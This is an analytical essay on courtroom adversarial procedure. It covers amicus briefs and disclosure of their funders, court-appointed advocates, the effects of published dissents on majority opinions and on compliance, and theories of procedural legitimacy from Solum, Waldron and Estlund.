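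An outsider's argument can decide a case even when neither party raised it. An all-white jury in Illinois had convicted Frank Teague, a Black man, after the prosecutor removed ten Black people from the pool. Teague asked the federal courts to extend the rule that juries must be drawn from a fair cross-section of the community. A conservative legal group argued in an amicus brief that new constitutional rules generally shouldn't help prisoners whose ordinary appeals were over. In *Teague v. Lane* (1989), four justices adopted a rule of this kind and ruled against Teague, though they acknowledged that only an amicus had raised the question. A majority of the Court soon accepted the rule, which has since kept many prisoners from benefiting from later decisions.

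Kearney and Merrill note that the Court generally refuses to consider points raised only by an amicus. When it wants to consider one, it seems much fairer to ask the parties for further briefs, as it did in the Illinois National Guard case, than to treat them the way it treated Teague.

The officers' claims in *Grutter* went untested for even longer. When the Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina in 2023, it left the service academies out of the decision, partly because no academy was a party. In 2024, a federal judge in Maryland held a trial on the Naval Academy's policy, with military witnesses and experts from both sides. He accepted that the policy served national security and ruled for the academy. The academy dropped the policy in 2025, before the appeals court had decided the case. The officers' argument did well at trial, but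 O'Connor could not have known that it would.

### Who recruits the friends, and who pays them

Many amicus briefs that look independent begin with a telephone call from a party's lawyer. *The Amicus Machine* (2016), by Larsen and Neal Devins, describes how specialist Supreme Court lawyers recruit suitable organisations and coordinate what each will say. Larsen and Devins think this does more good than harm, partly because it reduces repetition. Richard Posner, then chief judge of a federal appeals court, complained in 1997 that most of the amicus briefs he had read in 16 years merely duplicated the arguments of the side they supported. A coordinator can ask one group to write about history and another about costs. The justices should still be careful not to treat ten coordinated briefs as ten independent opinions.

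Some interests have no organisation to file a brief for them. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the family of a man killed by a police officer wanted notes from the officer's counselling sessions. Fourteen amicus briefs, most of them from organisations of therapists and social workers, supported a right to keep such notes out of court. None opposed it, and the Supreme Court recognised the right. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, wrote that no self-interested organisation exists to pursue the truth in federal courts. The people who stood to lose most were future litigants who didn't yet know they would need a therapist's evidence. Kearney and Merrill found no other case in the fifty years they studied with so large an advantage for one side, but counting briefs reveals an imbalance only when the other interests are organised enough to file some.

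An amicus must say whether a party's lawyer wrote any of its brief, and must name outsiders who helped to pay for it. In the 2018–19 term, the Supreme Court's clerk required crowdfunded briefs to name their donors under this rule, according to The National Law Journal's *A Calm but Impressive 2018-19 Term* (2019). But organisations don't have to name their own members. Suppose a chemical company gives a trade association $50,000 to file a brief. The association must name the company if it isn't a member, but can keep its name secret if it joined the week before. The association can also keep the name secret if the company makes a general donation and lets the association decide how to spend it.

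The judges and lawyers who draft the rules for federal appeals courts have spent years trying to close these gaps. A 2024 proposal would have required disclosure when a party supplied at least 25% of an amicus's annual revenue, and would have treated recent members who paid for a brief as outsiders. It would also have made private amici ask the court's permission to file even when the parties consented, according to *Proposed Amendments to Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 29* (2024), from the trial lawyers' association AAJ. The proposal drew more than 400 comment letters, and *Some FRAP 29 amendments move forward* (2025) reports that lawyers for plaintiffs and defendants united against part of it. The drafters kept the option of filing by consent and narrowly rejected the revenue test in April 2025.

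The provision on recent members lasted longer. It reached the Supreme Court in a package of changes, which the judiciary withdrew in March 2026 because of concerns about members' privacy. The Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules (2026) then voted 5–1 to remove the provision, so the chemical company that joined last week would remain anonymous. The remaining rule would require an amicus to disclose whether a party wrote or paid for any of its brief or has majority control of the organisation. A group less than a year old would also have to say when it was created. The committee that oversees the advisory committee approved this version unanimously in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Revised Amicus Disclosure Rule Advanced by Judicial Committee* (2026). The Supreme Court or Congress can still stop it, and on the usual timetable it could not take effect before December 2027.

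The concern about privacy is serious. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from obtaining the membership lists of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation whose members had good reason to fear reprisals. But the case for disclosing donors depends on what the brief contains. A judge can check an argument about a statute's wording without knowing who paid for it, whereas the source of an unexplained statistic matters a great deal. Requiring amici to file the data behind their figures would probably help judges more than a list of donors, and would not expose anyone's membership.

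### When the court appoints an opponent

Sometimes no party wants to defend the decision that the Supreme Court is reviewing. Tarahrick Terry was serving more than 15 years for a crime involving about four grams of crack cocaine, and argued that a 2018 law allowed a judge to shorten his sentence. The government had opposed him in the lower courts, but on the day its Supreme Court brief was due in 2021, it announced that it now agreed with him. The justices appointed a lawyer, Adam Mortara, as amicus to defend the lower court's ruling. They unanimously rejected the reading of the law that both parties now supported and held, as Mortara had argued, that Terry was not eligible for a shorter sentence.

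The practice is fairly common. The Supreme Court Institute (2025), which helps lawyers rehearse their arguments at Georgetown University, held five sessions in the 2024–25 term for advocates whom the Court had appointed to defend lower-court rulings. The justices also appoint lawyers to argue that the Court has no power to decide a case. In Edith Windsor's case, they appointed Vicki Jackson, a Harvard law professor, and rejected her argument.

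Brian Goldman (2011), in *Should the Supreme Court Stop Inviting Amici Curiae to Defend Abandoned Lower Court Decisions?*, questioned how the practice fits with a system that leaves disputes to the parties. The practice is easier to defend than what the Ninth Circuit did in Evelyn Sineneng-Smith's appeal, because the appointed lawyer usually defends an existing ruling rather than introducing a new issue. Katherine Shaw (2016), in *Friends of the Court: Evaluating the Supreme Court's Amicus Invitations*, drew attention to how the justices choose these lawyers, who are often their own former clerks, picked informally and without open competition. Former clerks tend to be very able, but justices who choose their own critics may choose people who think much as they do.

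No experiment has compared appointed advocates with committed ones in real appeals. The law students in the 1973 experiment searched harder for evidence when their assigned client was losing, so being assigned a side can be enough to make people work for it. An appointed lawyer also has a reputation to protect, and a Supreme Court argument is a good chance to improve it. Mill would have preferred someone who believed the argument, but a skilled appointed lawyer seems to be a good substitute when the question is about the wording of a statute, as it was in Terry's case.

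A court-appointed advocate is a weaker substitute for a real opponent when the dispute is about facts. Oklahoma had sentenced Richard Glossip to death for arranging the murder of his employer, Barry Van Treese. The state's attorney general later agreed with Glossip that prosecutors had let their main witness testify falsely about his own psychiatric treatment, and asked the courts to overturn the conviction. Oklahoma's highest criminal court refused. The US Supreme Court then appointed Christopher Michel to defend that refusal.

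Michel could argue from the documents in the case, but he had no client and could not call witnesses. Van Treese's family, who wanted the conviction to stand, were not parties and could only file an amicus brief. They argued that everyone had misread a prosecutor's handwritten notes, which they said recorded the witness's account of what Glossip's own lawyers had asked him. The Court ordered a new trial in February 2025. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, took up the family's account and argued that a lower court should at least have heard evidence about the notes before any court overturned the conviction.

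## Do published dissents improve the majority's reasons?

Barry Van Treese's family had to rely on an amicus brief, but Justice Clarence Thomas could include their account in a dissent, a published opinion by a judge who disagrees with the court's result. A dissenter has normally read the same papers and heard the same lawyers as the majority, and the Court releases both opinions together. Some judges think that arguing with a dissenting colleague improves their own opinions.

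### From the first vote to the published exchange

After hearing a case, the justices meet in private and cast provisional votes. If the Chief Justice is in the majority, he or she chooses who will write the Court's opinion. Otherwise, the most senior justice in the majority chooses. The writer sends a draft to the other justices. Those who agree sign on, sometimes after asking for changes, and anyone who disagrees can circulate a dissent. The writer may then revise the opinion to answer the dissent, and the dissenter may revise in turn.

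Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg often described how this worked in *United States v. Virginia* (1996). Her majority opinion held that the Virginia Military Institute, a state college, could not exclude women. Justice Antonin Scalia was the only dissenter. Ginsburg told the Academy of Achievement that he brought her a draft of his dissent before he was ready to show it to the other justices, because the Court's year was nearly over and he wanted to give her time to answer. She read it on a plane to Albany and spent the weekend working out restrained replies. Some of his complaints were petty, such as his objection that there was no "Charlottesville campus", as she had called it, only the University of Virginia. But he also pointed out what she called the "soft spots" in her argument.

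Ginsburg (2007) writes in *The Role of Dissenting Opinions* that the published opinion was "ever so much better" than her first draft. This is good evidence that Scalia's dissent made her rewrite the opinion, but weaker evidence that the rewriting helped, since authors tend to like their own revisions and Scalia was a close friend. In the published opinion, she accepted that some students benefit from single-sex education, and remarked that on this point the dissent "sees fire where there is no flame". She was obviously answering Scalia with that remark, but only her drafts could show whether he also prompted the concession.

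Scalia had nothing to bargain with, because seven justices were against him. Ginsburg could have left all the weak arguments in her opinion and still kept her majority. But she had a reason to fix them, because lawyers, reporters and later judges would read the two opinions side by side.

### The dissents nobody sees

Published dissents may make dissents seem less persuasive than they are. In the Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court dissents' role in shaping our laws*, former Solicitor General Paul Clement explains that a draft dissent becomes the majority opinion if it wins over enough justices, so the public mostly sees the ones that failed. Ginsburg once wrote a dissent for herself and one colleague that became the opinion of the Court, with only two justices dissenting. If all nine took part, five must have changed their minds.

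Justices withdraw other dissents before publication. Justice Louis Brandeis, who sat on the Court from 1916 to 1939, would drop a dissent if the majority softened its opinion. He sometimes dropped one without getting anything in return, if he thought the ruling would do little harm. He believed that in most matters settling a rule was more important than getting it right.

Such changes of mind are fairly common. Epstein, Landes and Posner, in *Why (and When) Judges Dissent* (2011), cite research finding that at least one justice switched sides between the first vote and publication in 36.6% of cases in the 1969–1985 terms. Most of the switchers joined the majority. Justice Byron White moved to the dissent in 3.3% of the cases where he had first voted with the majority, and to the majority in 22.5% of the cases where he had started in the minority. Dissenters therefore seem to lose more votes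 than they gain during the months of private argument. The figures don't show whether White had been wrong at first or had decided that the point was not worth a fight.

### Why judges keep their disagreements to themselves

Epstein and colleagues think that judges often disagree with the majority but don't dissent, because dissenting is too much trouble. They call this "dissent aversion". A judge has to write majority opinions, but dissents are optional. Writing one takes time, and it annoys the judges in the majority, who must then spend time answering it. She will also need their cooperation in later cases.

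Dissents are far less common in the federal appeals courts, which normally sit in panels of three, than in the Supreme Court. At least one justice dissented in 62% of Supreme Court cases, compared with dissents in 2.6% of all appeals court cases and 7.8% of a sample of published appeals court opinions. Published opinions are the better comparison because they tend to deal with harder questions.

Part of the gap arises because nine people are more likely to disagree than three. Suppose each judge independently has a 70% chance of favouring the side that appealed. Three judges will then disagree in 63% of cases (1 − 0.7³ − 0.3³), and nine judges in 96%. To get the rate of dissent, Epstein and colleagues multiply these figures by *d*, the judges' willingness to dissent when they disagree. In this model, nine judges can never disagree more than three times as often as three judges, whatever the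 starting probability. The Supreme Court's rate of dissent is about eight times the rate for published appeals decisions, so *d* appears to be much lower in the appeals courts. The true difference in *d* is probably smaller, because the justices choose their cases and often pick questions that have already divided lower courts.

Other patterns fit the theory. Dissents are rarer in appeals courts with heavier caseloads and in smaller courts, where the same judges sit together more often and have more reason to stay on good terms. The Supreme Court fits less well, because its members always sit together but dissent often. Epstein and colleagues suggest that the justices don't mind this much because they have less work, with each writing eight to ten majority opinions a year compared with an average of 54 for an appeals judge. This explanation is plausible but somewhat ad hoc.

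If the theory is right, a unanimous appeals decision is weak evidence that the judges agreed. Epstein and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers. In their example, presidents of one party appointed seven of a court's judges and presidents of the other appointed five. A judge outnumbered on a panel disagrees with the other two in 40% of cases but publishes only a quarter of those disagreements. About 8% of the court's cases would then have a dissent, which is close to the real figure, compared with about 32% if the judges published every disagreement.

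### Longer opinions and better ones

The majority's extra work shows in the length of its opinions. In the sample of appeals decisions, majority opinions averaged 4,733 words with a dissent and 3,354 without one, a difference of 41%. The difference was about as large after Epstein and colleagues adjusted for caseload, subject and whether the judges had overturned the decision below. The paper's introduction, however, puts the difference at about 20%.

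In Supreme Court cases with a hearing and a signed opinion, and after adjustment for the importance of the case, a single dissent added about 1,000 words to the majority opinion if the majority mentioned it. If the majority didn't mention it, the dissent added only 277 words, which could be chance. Separate opinions by justices who agreed with the result made no measurable difference to the majority opinion's length. So the extra words seem to be mostly replies to the dissent.

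Length is still a weak measure of quality. A majority may use a thousand extra words to answer the dissent's best argument, or to repeat its own argument and add insults. Difficult cases also tend to produce both long opinions and dissents, and Epstein and colleagues could adjust for difficulty only roughly. A dissent may even do harm if it exaggerates how far the ruling goes to alarm readers, because lawyers in later cases may quote the exaggeration.

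A better test would be to list a dissent's objections, then compare the majority's first draft with its published opinion to see which objections the writer dealt with in revision. Several retired justices left their drafts to libraries, so researchers could do this for at least some cases.

Later judges seldom use dissents directly. For Supreme Court cases with one dissent, Epstein and colleagues found that later opinions of the Court cited the majority 7.8 times on average and the dissent 0.24 times. Justice Benjamin Curtis's dissent from the *Dred Scott* ruling that Black Americans could not be citizens is a famous exception. Most dissents that improve the law probably do so by changing what the majority writes in the same case.

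### A witness on the panel

A judge may not need to write a dissent to have this effect. In *Judicial Partisanship and Obedience to Legal Doctrine* (1998), Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller studied rulings on government agencies by the federal appeals court in Washington. A Supreme Court precedent then in force required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. When doing so conflicted with the judges' politics, panels whose members all came from one political camp followed the precedent 33% of the time, compared with 62% for panels with one member from the other camp.

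The third judge could not outvote the other two, but Cross and Tiller argue that she mattered as a potential whistleblower. If the majority ignored the precedent, she could expose this in a published dissent, and a higher court might step in. The other two therefore had a reason to follow the precedent, and she did not need to write a dissent.

Epstein and colleagues also mention the possibility that the third judge raises points the others have overlooked. But they prefer the explanation that, if she cares more about the result than her colleagues do, one of them may give way to avoid a quarrel, perhaps hoping for a favour in return.

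It matters which explanation is right, because a whistleblower has power only when the law is on her side, while a stubborn judge can win concessions for a bad argument. Cross and Tiller's cases fit whistleblowing well, since the outnumbered judge wanted the others to follow a binding precedent. But she would usually have liked the result the precedent required, so the figures don't rule out stubbornness.

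Epstein and colleagues use the whistleblower idea to argue that a judge who can seriously embarrass the majority should win concessions in private. They conclude that published dissents are usually "mistakes" by judges who overestimated how much they could embarrass the majority. That may be true of some appeals panels, but it seems too strong for the Supreme Court, where no higher court can correct the majority and a justice with an excellent argument can easily lose.

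### Courts that speak with one voice

Many European judges can't make this threat, because their courts don't publish dissents. Ginsburg explains in her lecture that the European Union's Court of Justice and all French courts issue collective judgments that name no author and reveal no disagreement, partly to make the law look stable.

Secrecy also protects the judges. Members of the EU court serve six-year terms, and their national governments decide whether to nominate them again. A judge who published a vote against her own government might not be renominated. In countries such as France, most judges join the profession soon after university and depend on senior colleagues for promotion, which gives them another reason not to disagree with those colleagues publicly.

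The judges can still argue in private, but the minority has no way to show outsiders which arguments the majority failed to answer. The EU court has a partial substitute in its advocates general, members of the court who have no vote. In cases that raise new legal questions, one of them publishes a reasoned opinion before the judges decide. If the judges reject it, readers can compare its reasoning with the judgment. But the advocate general writes first, so cannot point out weaknesses in the judges' reasons.

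Germany's Constitutional Court has allowed published dissents since 1970. Its judges serve a single twelve-year term, so dissenting can't hurt their chances of reappointment. According to *Judicial Dissent* (2010), a judge who plans to dissent must say so by the end of the deliberations, which gives the other judges some warning. German judges usually save their dissents for fundamental disagreements. In some cases that deeply divided the country, the court wanted to show that it was divided too, so that the losing side would know its arguments had found some support.

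Judges who dissent in public need some protection from people they might offend. A long, non-renewable term protects them without keeping their arguments secret. The European Court of Human Rights, which publishes signed dissents, used to give its judges renewable terms, which exposed them to pressure from their governments. Since 2010, its judges have served a single nine-year term.

Secure judges can still come under pressure from each other. Donald (2019), a federal appeals judge, writes about this in *Judicial Independence, Collegiality, and the Problem of Dissent in Multi-Member Courts*. She weighs the costs of dissent to the judge and the court, and concludes that the right to dissent is a "pillar of judicial independence".

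### Ammunition for the losing side

Even if dissents improve the reasons, they may make a ruling easier to resist. Judges have long worried about this. In the early years of the US Supreme Court, each justice gave a separate opinion. John Marshall, who became Chief Justice in 1801, introduced a single opinion for the whole Court to strengthen its authority. Ulman (2025) argues that today's justices could defend the Court's perceived legitimacy against political attacks by seeking more consensus.

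In *The Dilemma of Dissent* (2020), Daniel Naurin and Øyvind Stiansen studied whether dissent affects compliance with two human rights courts, whose judgments governments often fail to carry out. One of them, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, orders states to take steps such as paying compensation, changing a law or prosecuting someone, and later checks whether they have complied. Naurin and Stiansen examined 1,272 of these orders. After adjusting for the type of order and signs of resistance from the government, they estimated a 24% chance of full compliance if a judge had dissented and 56% if the judges were unanimous.

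The gap is large but rests on few cases. Only 80 of the orders drew a dissent, and those orders came from 11 judgments against six countries. Most of the dissenters were temporary judges appointed by the government being sued. A government determined to resist may be more likely to appoint a judge who will dissent, and the adjustments may not fully account for that determination.

The evidence from the European Court of Human Rights is broader, and the effect is smaller. Among 3,735 judgments, those with at least one dissent in the government's favour took about five months longer to carry out. Those where three of the seven judges sided with the government took close to eight months longer. The typical judgment took more than four years.

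A dissent might help a government that wants to delay complying with a ruling. In 2005 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Britain's ban on voting by prisoners. When the House of Lords debated how to respond, Lord Scott pointed out that five of the 17 judges had dissented and said he found them far more convincing. Naurin observes in a shorter article that a dissent may reduce the majority's authority in this way even if it has improved the majority's reasoning.

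Salamone (2011), in *Public Perceptions of Judicial Unanimity and Dissent*, found signs of the opposite effect among ordinary Americans. He gave 600 people short descriptions of invented Supreme Court rulings that reported a unanimous vote, an 8–1 split or a 5–4 split, or didn't mention the vote. Those who disagreed with a ruling could accept it as the final word or say that someone should try to change it.

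In a case about whether employers may read messages on company phones, dissent increased opponents' willingness to accept the ruling by about 30 percentage points, whether the vote was 8–1 or 5–4. Salamone suggests that people who lose feel better about a ruling when they learn that some judges took their side. He repeated this explanation in *Judicial Consensus and Public Opinion* (2014).

Salamone's other results are mixed. The vote made no measurable difference in a case about same-sex unions, on which most people already had strong views. In a dull case about contract disputes, opponents were more accepting of the ruling when the vote was 9–0 or 8–1. So an 8–1 vote helped in two cases, but he credits the lone dissenter in one and the large majority in the other. Each group had only about 60 or 70 opponents of the ruling, and the 30-point increase became statistically significant only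 after he adjusted for differences between the groups. It is plausible that dissent can help the losing side accept a ruling, but these results are weak evidence for it.

Still, both findings could be true. Salamone's respondents had nothing at stake and didn't have to comply with anything, so learning that a judge agreed with them might have been enough. A government that loses a human rights case has to pay someone or change a law, and its lawyers and politicians can cite the dissent as a reason to do neither. Strength of feeling may matter too. Dissent had no soothing effect in the case about same-sex unions, and governments that resist human rights judgments tend to care a great deal about the issue. In such disputes, a dissent may help the losers resist the judgment even if it does little to console them.

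### What a dissenter needs

Scalia had seen the whole record of the case, so he knew which parts of Ginsburg's argument were weak. The majority had no practical way to remove him for embarrassing it, and he could publish without its permission. Few other critics have all of these advantages. Amicus briefs are written before there is a majority opinion to criticise, and judges on the EU court may not publish dissents. An employee who objects to a company's rules usually depends on the company for access, a job and permission to speak.

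These advantages are no use to a judge who dissents without giving reasons. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court upheld a Virginia law under which the state planned to sterilise Carrie Buck, whom officials had labelled "feeble minded". Donald notes that the report of the case records only that Justice Pierce Butler dissented. Butler thought that dissents seldom helped the law and often did harm. Buck badly needed someone to argue for her, because her own lawyer had been a director of the institution that wanted to sterilise her. Butler gave the majority no argument to answer, and it dealt with her rights in a few paragraphs.

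A dissent that fails to move the majority can still have consequences. Lilly Ledbetter was a manager at a Goodyear tyre plant in Alabama, where men doing similar work earned at least 15% more than she did. A jury found that this was because of her sex. In 2007, five justices ruled that she had complained too late, because the law gave her 180 days from each decision about her pay. Ginsburg, dissenting, objected that employees often don't know what their colleagues earn. She read a summary aloud in court, which justices rarely do, and urged Congress to correct the ruling. President George W. Bush's administration threatened to veto a bill that would have done so, but Congress changed the law in 2009, after he had left office.

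## Does answering the losing side make a ruling legitimate?

The new law left the ruling against Lilly Ledbetter in place, and she never received the money the jury had awarded her. She had to accept the judgment even though four of the nine justices agreed with her, which gave her good grounds for thinking it was wrong. In *Procedural Justice*, Solum (2004) asks how a court's authority can oblige people to comply with a judgment when they have good reason to think it is wrong, and he calls this the "hard question."

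One answer is that courts that hear both sides get more cases right, so people should accept the occasional mistake. Another is that a court that listens to the loser and answers her has treated her with respect, even if it gets her case wrong. Many lawyers would give both answers, but they can lead to different conclusions. If hearing both sides made judges less accurate, anyone who cared only about accuracy would have to give up hearings, while someone who valued them as a form of respect could keep them.

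In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, the legal philosopher Waldron (2006) gives an example of someone having the right to decide for a reason that doesn't depend on results. A bus passenger may judge better than a mother whether her child deserves a telling-off, but the decision still belongs to the mother.

### From mistakes to a right to be heard

Solum argues that hearings matter for more than accuracy. His argument has roughly these steps:

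1. Courts will always make some mistakes.
2. Governments expect losers to comply even with mistaken rulings, so losers can fairly ask for a reason to comply that doesn't depend on the ruling being right.
3. The general accuracy of the courts is not a good enough reason for someone whose own case they got wrong.
4. A chance to take part helps to supply the missing reason. Without it, a loser can always object that the court never considered some fact or argument of hers. If she had the chance and didn't use it, she can't.
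5. A ruling is therefore legitimate only if the people it binds had a real chance to make their case and learn the court's reasons.

Solum doesn't think a hearing is enough by itself. Even a scrupulously fair trial can produce an unjust result if crucial information never comes out, so he also requires courts to aim at the legally correct outcome.

Courts make mistakes, and Solum says it would be monstrous to try to eliminate them all if this meant people had to spend their whole lives on a single dispute. Losers may also ask why they should comply. A government could force them to, but most people would rather live under courts that can give them a reason.

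The claim about accuracy is easier to attack. Suppose someone told Ledbetter that she would have agreed beforehand to whichever system made the fewest mistakes. Solum replies that the most accurate system overall may be bad at her kind of case. For example, a court that decides everything on paper might be right 95% of the time in general, but only 70% of the time when the case depends on a witness's memory. Solum also replies that she might have insisted on a right to be heard as a condition of agreeing to any system.

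But a court could deal with the witness problem by holding hearings only where they improve accuracy. And Solum assumes most of what he wants to prove if he supposes that Ledbetter would have insisted on a hearing regardless of its effect on accuracy. He makes much the same complaint about opponents who imagine people choosing a legal system with only their own welfare in mind.

In *Justice Is Conflict* (2000), the British philosopher Stuart Hampshire argued that people will never agree on what a just society looks like, and that even one person's values conflict. He thought rivals could still share a way of handling conflict, based on the old maxim about hearing the other side. In his view, everyone who reasons already has some grasp of this principle, because anyone who thinks a question through in private weighs the case for and against, much as a court does. When institutions apply this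 principle fairly, losers have a reason to respect the outcome even if they still think it unjust.

A dictator, however, could weigh the opposition's arguments in private and never let the opposition speak. Hampshire's defenders can reply that rivals who have to live together need a procedure they can all watch, and nobody can check what the dictator considered. This is a good reason for public hearings, though it will persuade only people who prefer a settlement to a fight.

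### Two courts with the same correct answer

Suppose Ada and Bea run cafés in neighbouring towns. Each loses permission to put tables outside because the tables leave less room on the pavement than the law requires. The facts and the rules are the same, and both decisions are correct. Ada's judge hears her argue that a lamp post caused the problem, and explains that the gap must meet the legal minimum regardless of what narrows it. Bea's judge reads the inspector's file and sends her a one-line order.

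Bea can't complain about the result. Her obvious complaint is that the judge took a risk with her business by ruling without knowing what she would have said, like a driver who runs a red light and happens to hit nobody. This complaint is serious, but it is about the accuracy of the ruling.

To find out whether she has any other complaint, we have to remove the risk. Solum imagines a criminal court, which he names Star Chamber after an old English court, that never makes a mistake but meets in secret and excludes the defendant. The defendant is guilty and knows it, yet Solum thinks the procedure is unfair to him. Letting him watch but not speak would be "more horrifying" in some ways. Letting him send in a statement would be better but still unfair, because he couldn't tell what was worth saying without knowing what the court was discussing.

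Even if Bea's judge were equally reliable, she could still complain that he gave her an order without an explanation. She also had no chance to object to the law itself. Solum points out that people sometimes want to make an argument they know will lose, because they think a law is unjust and feel obliged to say so.

Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, doubted that such complaints matter much. He distinguished "bare harm", such as frustration, from the "moral harm" of suffering an injustice. He thought that talk of treating people as people doesn't show that a faceless decision does them an injustice. Solum replies that the injustice lies in claiming authority over people who had no chance to take part. But this won't persuade someone who thinks a court that is always right has all the authority it needs.

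The infallible court is also a problem for Solum, who insists that a hearing must be able to affect the result. If the court is certain to be right, a hearing could change the result only by making it wrong. Bea's right to a real hearing would then be a right to try to mislead the judge, and if she succeeded, wheelchair users still couldn't get past her tables. She seems to have a genuine complaint about the missing explanation, but a much smaller one than she would have against a fallible judge.

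### A hearing that could change something

Louis Kaplow, a Harvard economist and lawyer, suspected that people who complain about not getting a hearing are really complaining about losing. He observed that winners seldom make this complaint, and asked whether anyone would value an appearance that could not affect the decision.

Solum replies that an appearance of that kind is not a hearing. A hearing has value only if it could change the result, but that doesn't mean its only value is in producing better results. Similarly, a citizen's vote matters even if her candidate wins by thousands, but it would mean nothing if officials threw the ballots away unopened.

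Harel and Kahana, in *The Easy Core Case for Judicial Review*, apply the argument from respect to judicial review, the power of courts to decide whether laws violate constitutional rights. They think people whose rights are at stake are entitled to voice their grievance, receive a justification and have the decision reconsidered. In their view, this entitlement justifies judicial review whether or not courts are good at protecting rights. Eylon and Harel, in *The Right to Judicial Review*, go further and say judicial review would be justified even if it weakened the protection of rights.

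Estlund (2015), in *Comments on Alon Harel, Why Law Matters*, is suspicious of Harel's claim that the value of a hearing has nothing to do with finding the right answer. The hearing Harel describes looks exactly like a procedure for finding it. Estlund compares the claim to arguing that everyone has a right to screening, medicine and hospital treatment for reasons unrelated to health.

He then asks what purpose each part of the hearing would serve. If people only need to speak and receive a justification, a panel of court reporters could listen carefully and read out an answer that judges had written beforehand. If they only need a new decision, the court could flip a coin. And if the aim is to respond to the complainant's objections, it is odd that outsiders and the judges may add arguments she never thought of.

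Estlund proposes combining accuracy and respect, and uses jury trials as a model. Much of a trial makes sense only as a way to discover whether the defendant committed the crime, but some rules sacrifice accuracy for fairness, such as excluding evidence the police obtained improperly. A wrong verdict can still be legitimate because it came from a procedure that is both fair and reasonably good at finding the truth.

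This seems to be the best version of the argument. Asking a court to reconsider makes sense only if argument might show that it was wrong. Its weakness is that it makes legitimacy depend partly on whether hearing both sides improves decisions, and the experimental evidence on that is encouraging but mixed.

### Precedents and the people who had no say in them

A precedent binds many people who had no part in the case. Patrick Thompson could tell his trial judge that the Seventh Circuit's decision in someone else's case was wrong, but the judge had to follow it anyway, so that part of the hearing didn't count under Solum's own test.

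One reply is that a precedent resembles a statute, and nobody expects a personal hearing before Congress passes a law. Solum says that participation takes different forms in different settings, and that in legislation it consists of voting and free speech. But citizens don't vote on precedents, so this doesn't explain why a predecessor's loss should decide Thompson's case.

Another reply is that somebody with the same interest has already made the argument. Owen Fiss, a Yale law professor, held that in large cases about how institutions treat whole groups, every interest needs a representative but not every person does. Solum answers with an example in which a creditor sues a competent adult, and the court appoints a capable guardian to argue for her instead of letting her take part. If she loses and knows the court made a mistake, she has good reason to reject its authority. Solum accepts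 representatives only where people can't practicably speak for themselves, and wants those people to be able to challenge a bad representative. Thompson had no chance to challenge the lawyers in the earlier case.

The most convincing reply is that people can contest a precedent later, by arguing that their case is different or by asking a higher court to overrule the decision, as Thompson did. Few people get as far as the Supreme Court, but published reasons help the rest by showing them which arguments the judges considered. The Supreme Court held in 1925 that a case doesn't settle a question that nobody raised and the judges didn't decide. A precedent therefore has a better claim on people who had no say in it if the judges answered the arguments those people would have made.

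### Equal rights, unequal lawyers

Solum wants people to have an "equal and meaningful" opportunity to argue. Courts often give both sides the same formal opportunity. A court that limits the plaintiff to thirty written questions, for example, normally gives the defendant thirty too. In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the American law professor Marc Galanter explained why formal equality may not help much. He contrasted "one-shotters", such as a couple getting divorced or a person injured in a car accident, with "repeat players", such as insurance companies and landlords. Repeat players hire specialists, write the contracts, know the court staff and can risk losing some cases.

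Litigants who face many similar claims can also choose which cases become precedents. Suppose 1,000 people have claims against an insurer that turn on the same unclear clause about flooding. The insurer pays the ten with the best cases in full, so their arguments never reach a judge. Then it fights one claimant with poor evidence and an inexperienced lawyer, wins on appeal, and uses the precedent against the other 989. The court heard and answered the claimant who lost, but it answered only a weak version of the argument that the others also needed to make.

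Galanter doubted that better legal rules alone would change this, and thought one-shotters would gain more by organising into groups that could act as repeat players, such as tenants' unions. Solum's principles require courts to award lawyers' fees to people who sue over violations of their basic liberties, which would help someone whom the police had mistreated but not the flood victims. A hearing with unequal lawyers still has some value, since even a bad lawyer can raise a point the judge has missed. But the inequality does suggest that legitimacy comes in degrees, and that a court which answers only what the parties manage to say can't claim full legitimacy for having heard them.

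### Judges, voters and the moral question

Waldron objects to judges having the power to overrule legislators on questions of rights. He assumes a society with a working democracy, where most people take rights seriously but disagree about what they are. His argument does little to undermine rulings like the one in Thompson's case, because the judges there were interpreting a law that elected politicians had written.

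Waldron first complains about what the judges discuss. In *Roe v. Wade* (1973), the Supreme Court recognised a constitutional right to abortion in an opinion of about fifty pages. Waldron found only a couple of paragraphs on why reproductive freedom matters, and a few on the status of the fetus that mostly recorded how much people disagree about it. He contrasts this with a 1966 debate in the British House of Commons on a bill to liberalise abortion law. The debate fills about a hundred pages of the official record, and members on both sides argued directly about the fetus and the predicament of pregnant women. Even opponents who could see they would lose praised how the others had listened, and Waldron asks whether anyone opposed to abortion ever said that about *Roe*.

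Waldron compares an excellent debate with an opinion that many supporters of abortion rights also found weak. He admits that legislators sometimes panic or repeat slogans, but he considers that a failure to do their job, whereas judges who dwell on texts and precedents are doing theirs.

Elena Kagan, who later joined the Supreme Court, suggested to Waldron that this way of arguing is more appropriate if the aim is to protect legal rights rather than moral ones. Waldron was not convinced, because he thinks a good procedure has to address the human interests involved. Kagan's reply works well for Thompson, who wanted to know what "false" meant rather than whether half-truths are ethical. It is less persuasive when the text is as vague as "liberty".

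Waldron thinks judges concentrate on legal authorities because they worry about their right to decide such questions. He quotes Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote in a 1992 abortion case that the public mostly left the justices alone while they stuck to lawyers' work, but that people should demonstrate against them if they are making value judgments. Judges who keep to the text may never answer the loser's moral objection, but to answer it they have to explain why their moral views should count for more than hers.

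Waldron's other complaint is about equality. He imagines a citizen who disagrees with a decision and asks why these particular people made it, and why they didn't give more weight to her side. Legislators can reply that voters chose them in elections that counted everyone's vote equally, and that majority rule then treated each view alike. The justices can reply that an elected president nominated them and elected senators approved them, but that is a much weaker reply. AI companies can't say even that. The justices also decide by majority vote when they disagree, although they don't represent anyone.

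Eylon and Harel answer that a hearing is itself a way of taking part, so it doesn't conflict with equal democratic participation. Waldron accepts that lawsuits give citizens another way into politics, but calls that route "undisciplined by the principles of political equality". He says people go to court when they want their opinions to count for more than elections would allow.

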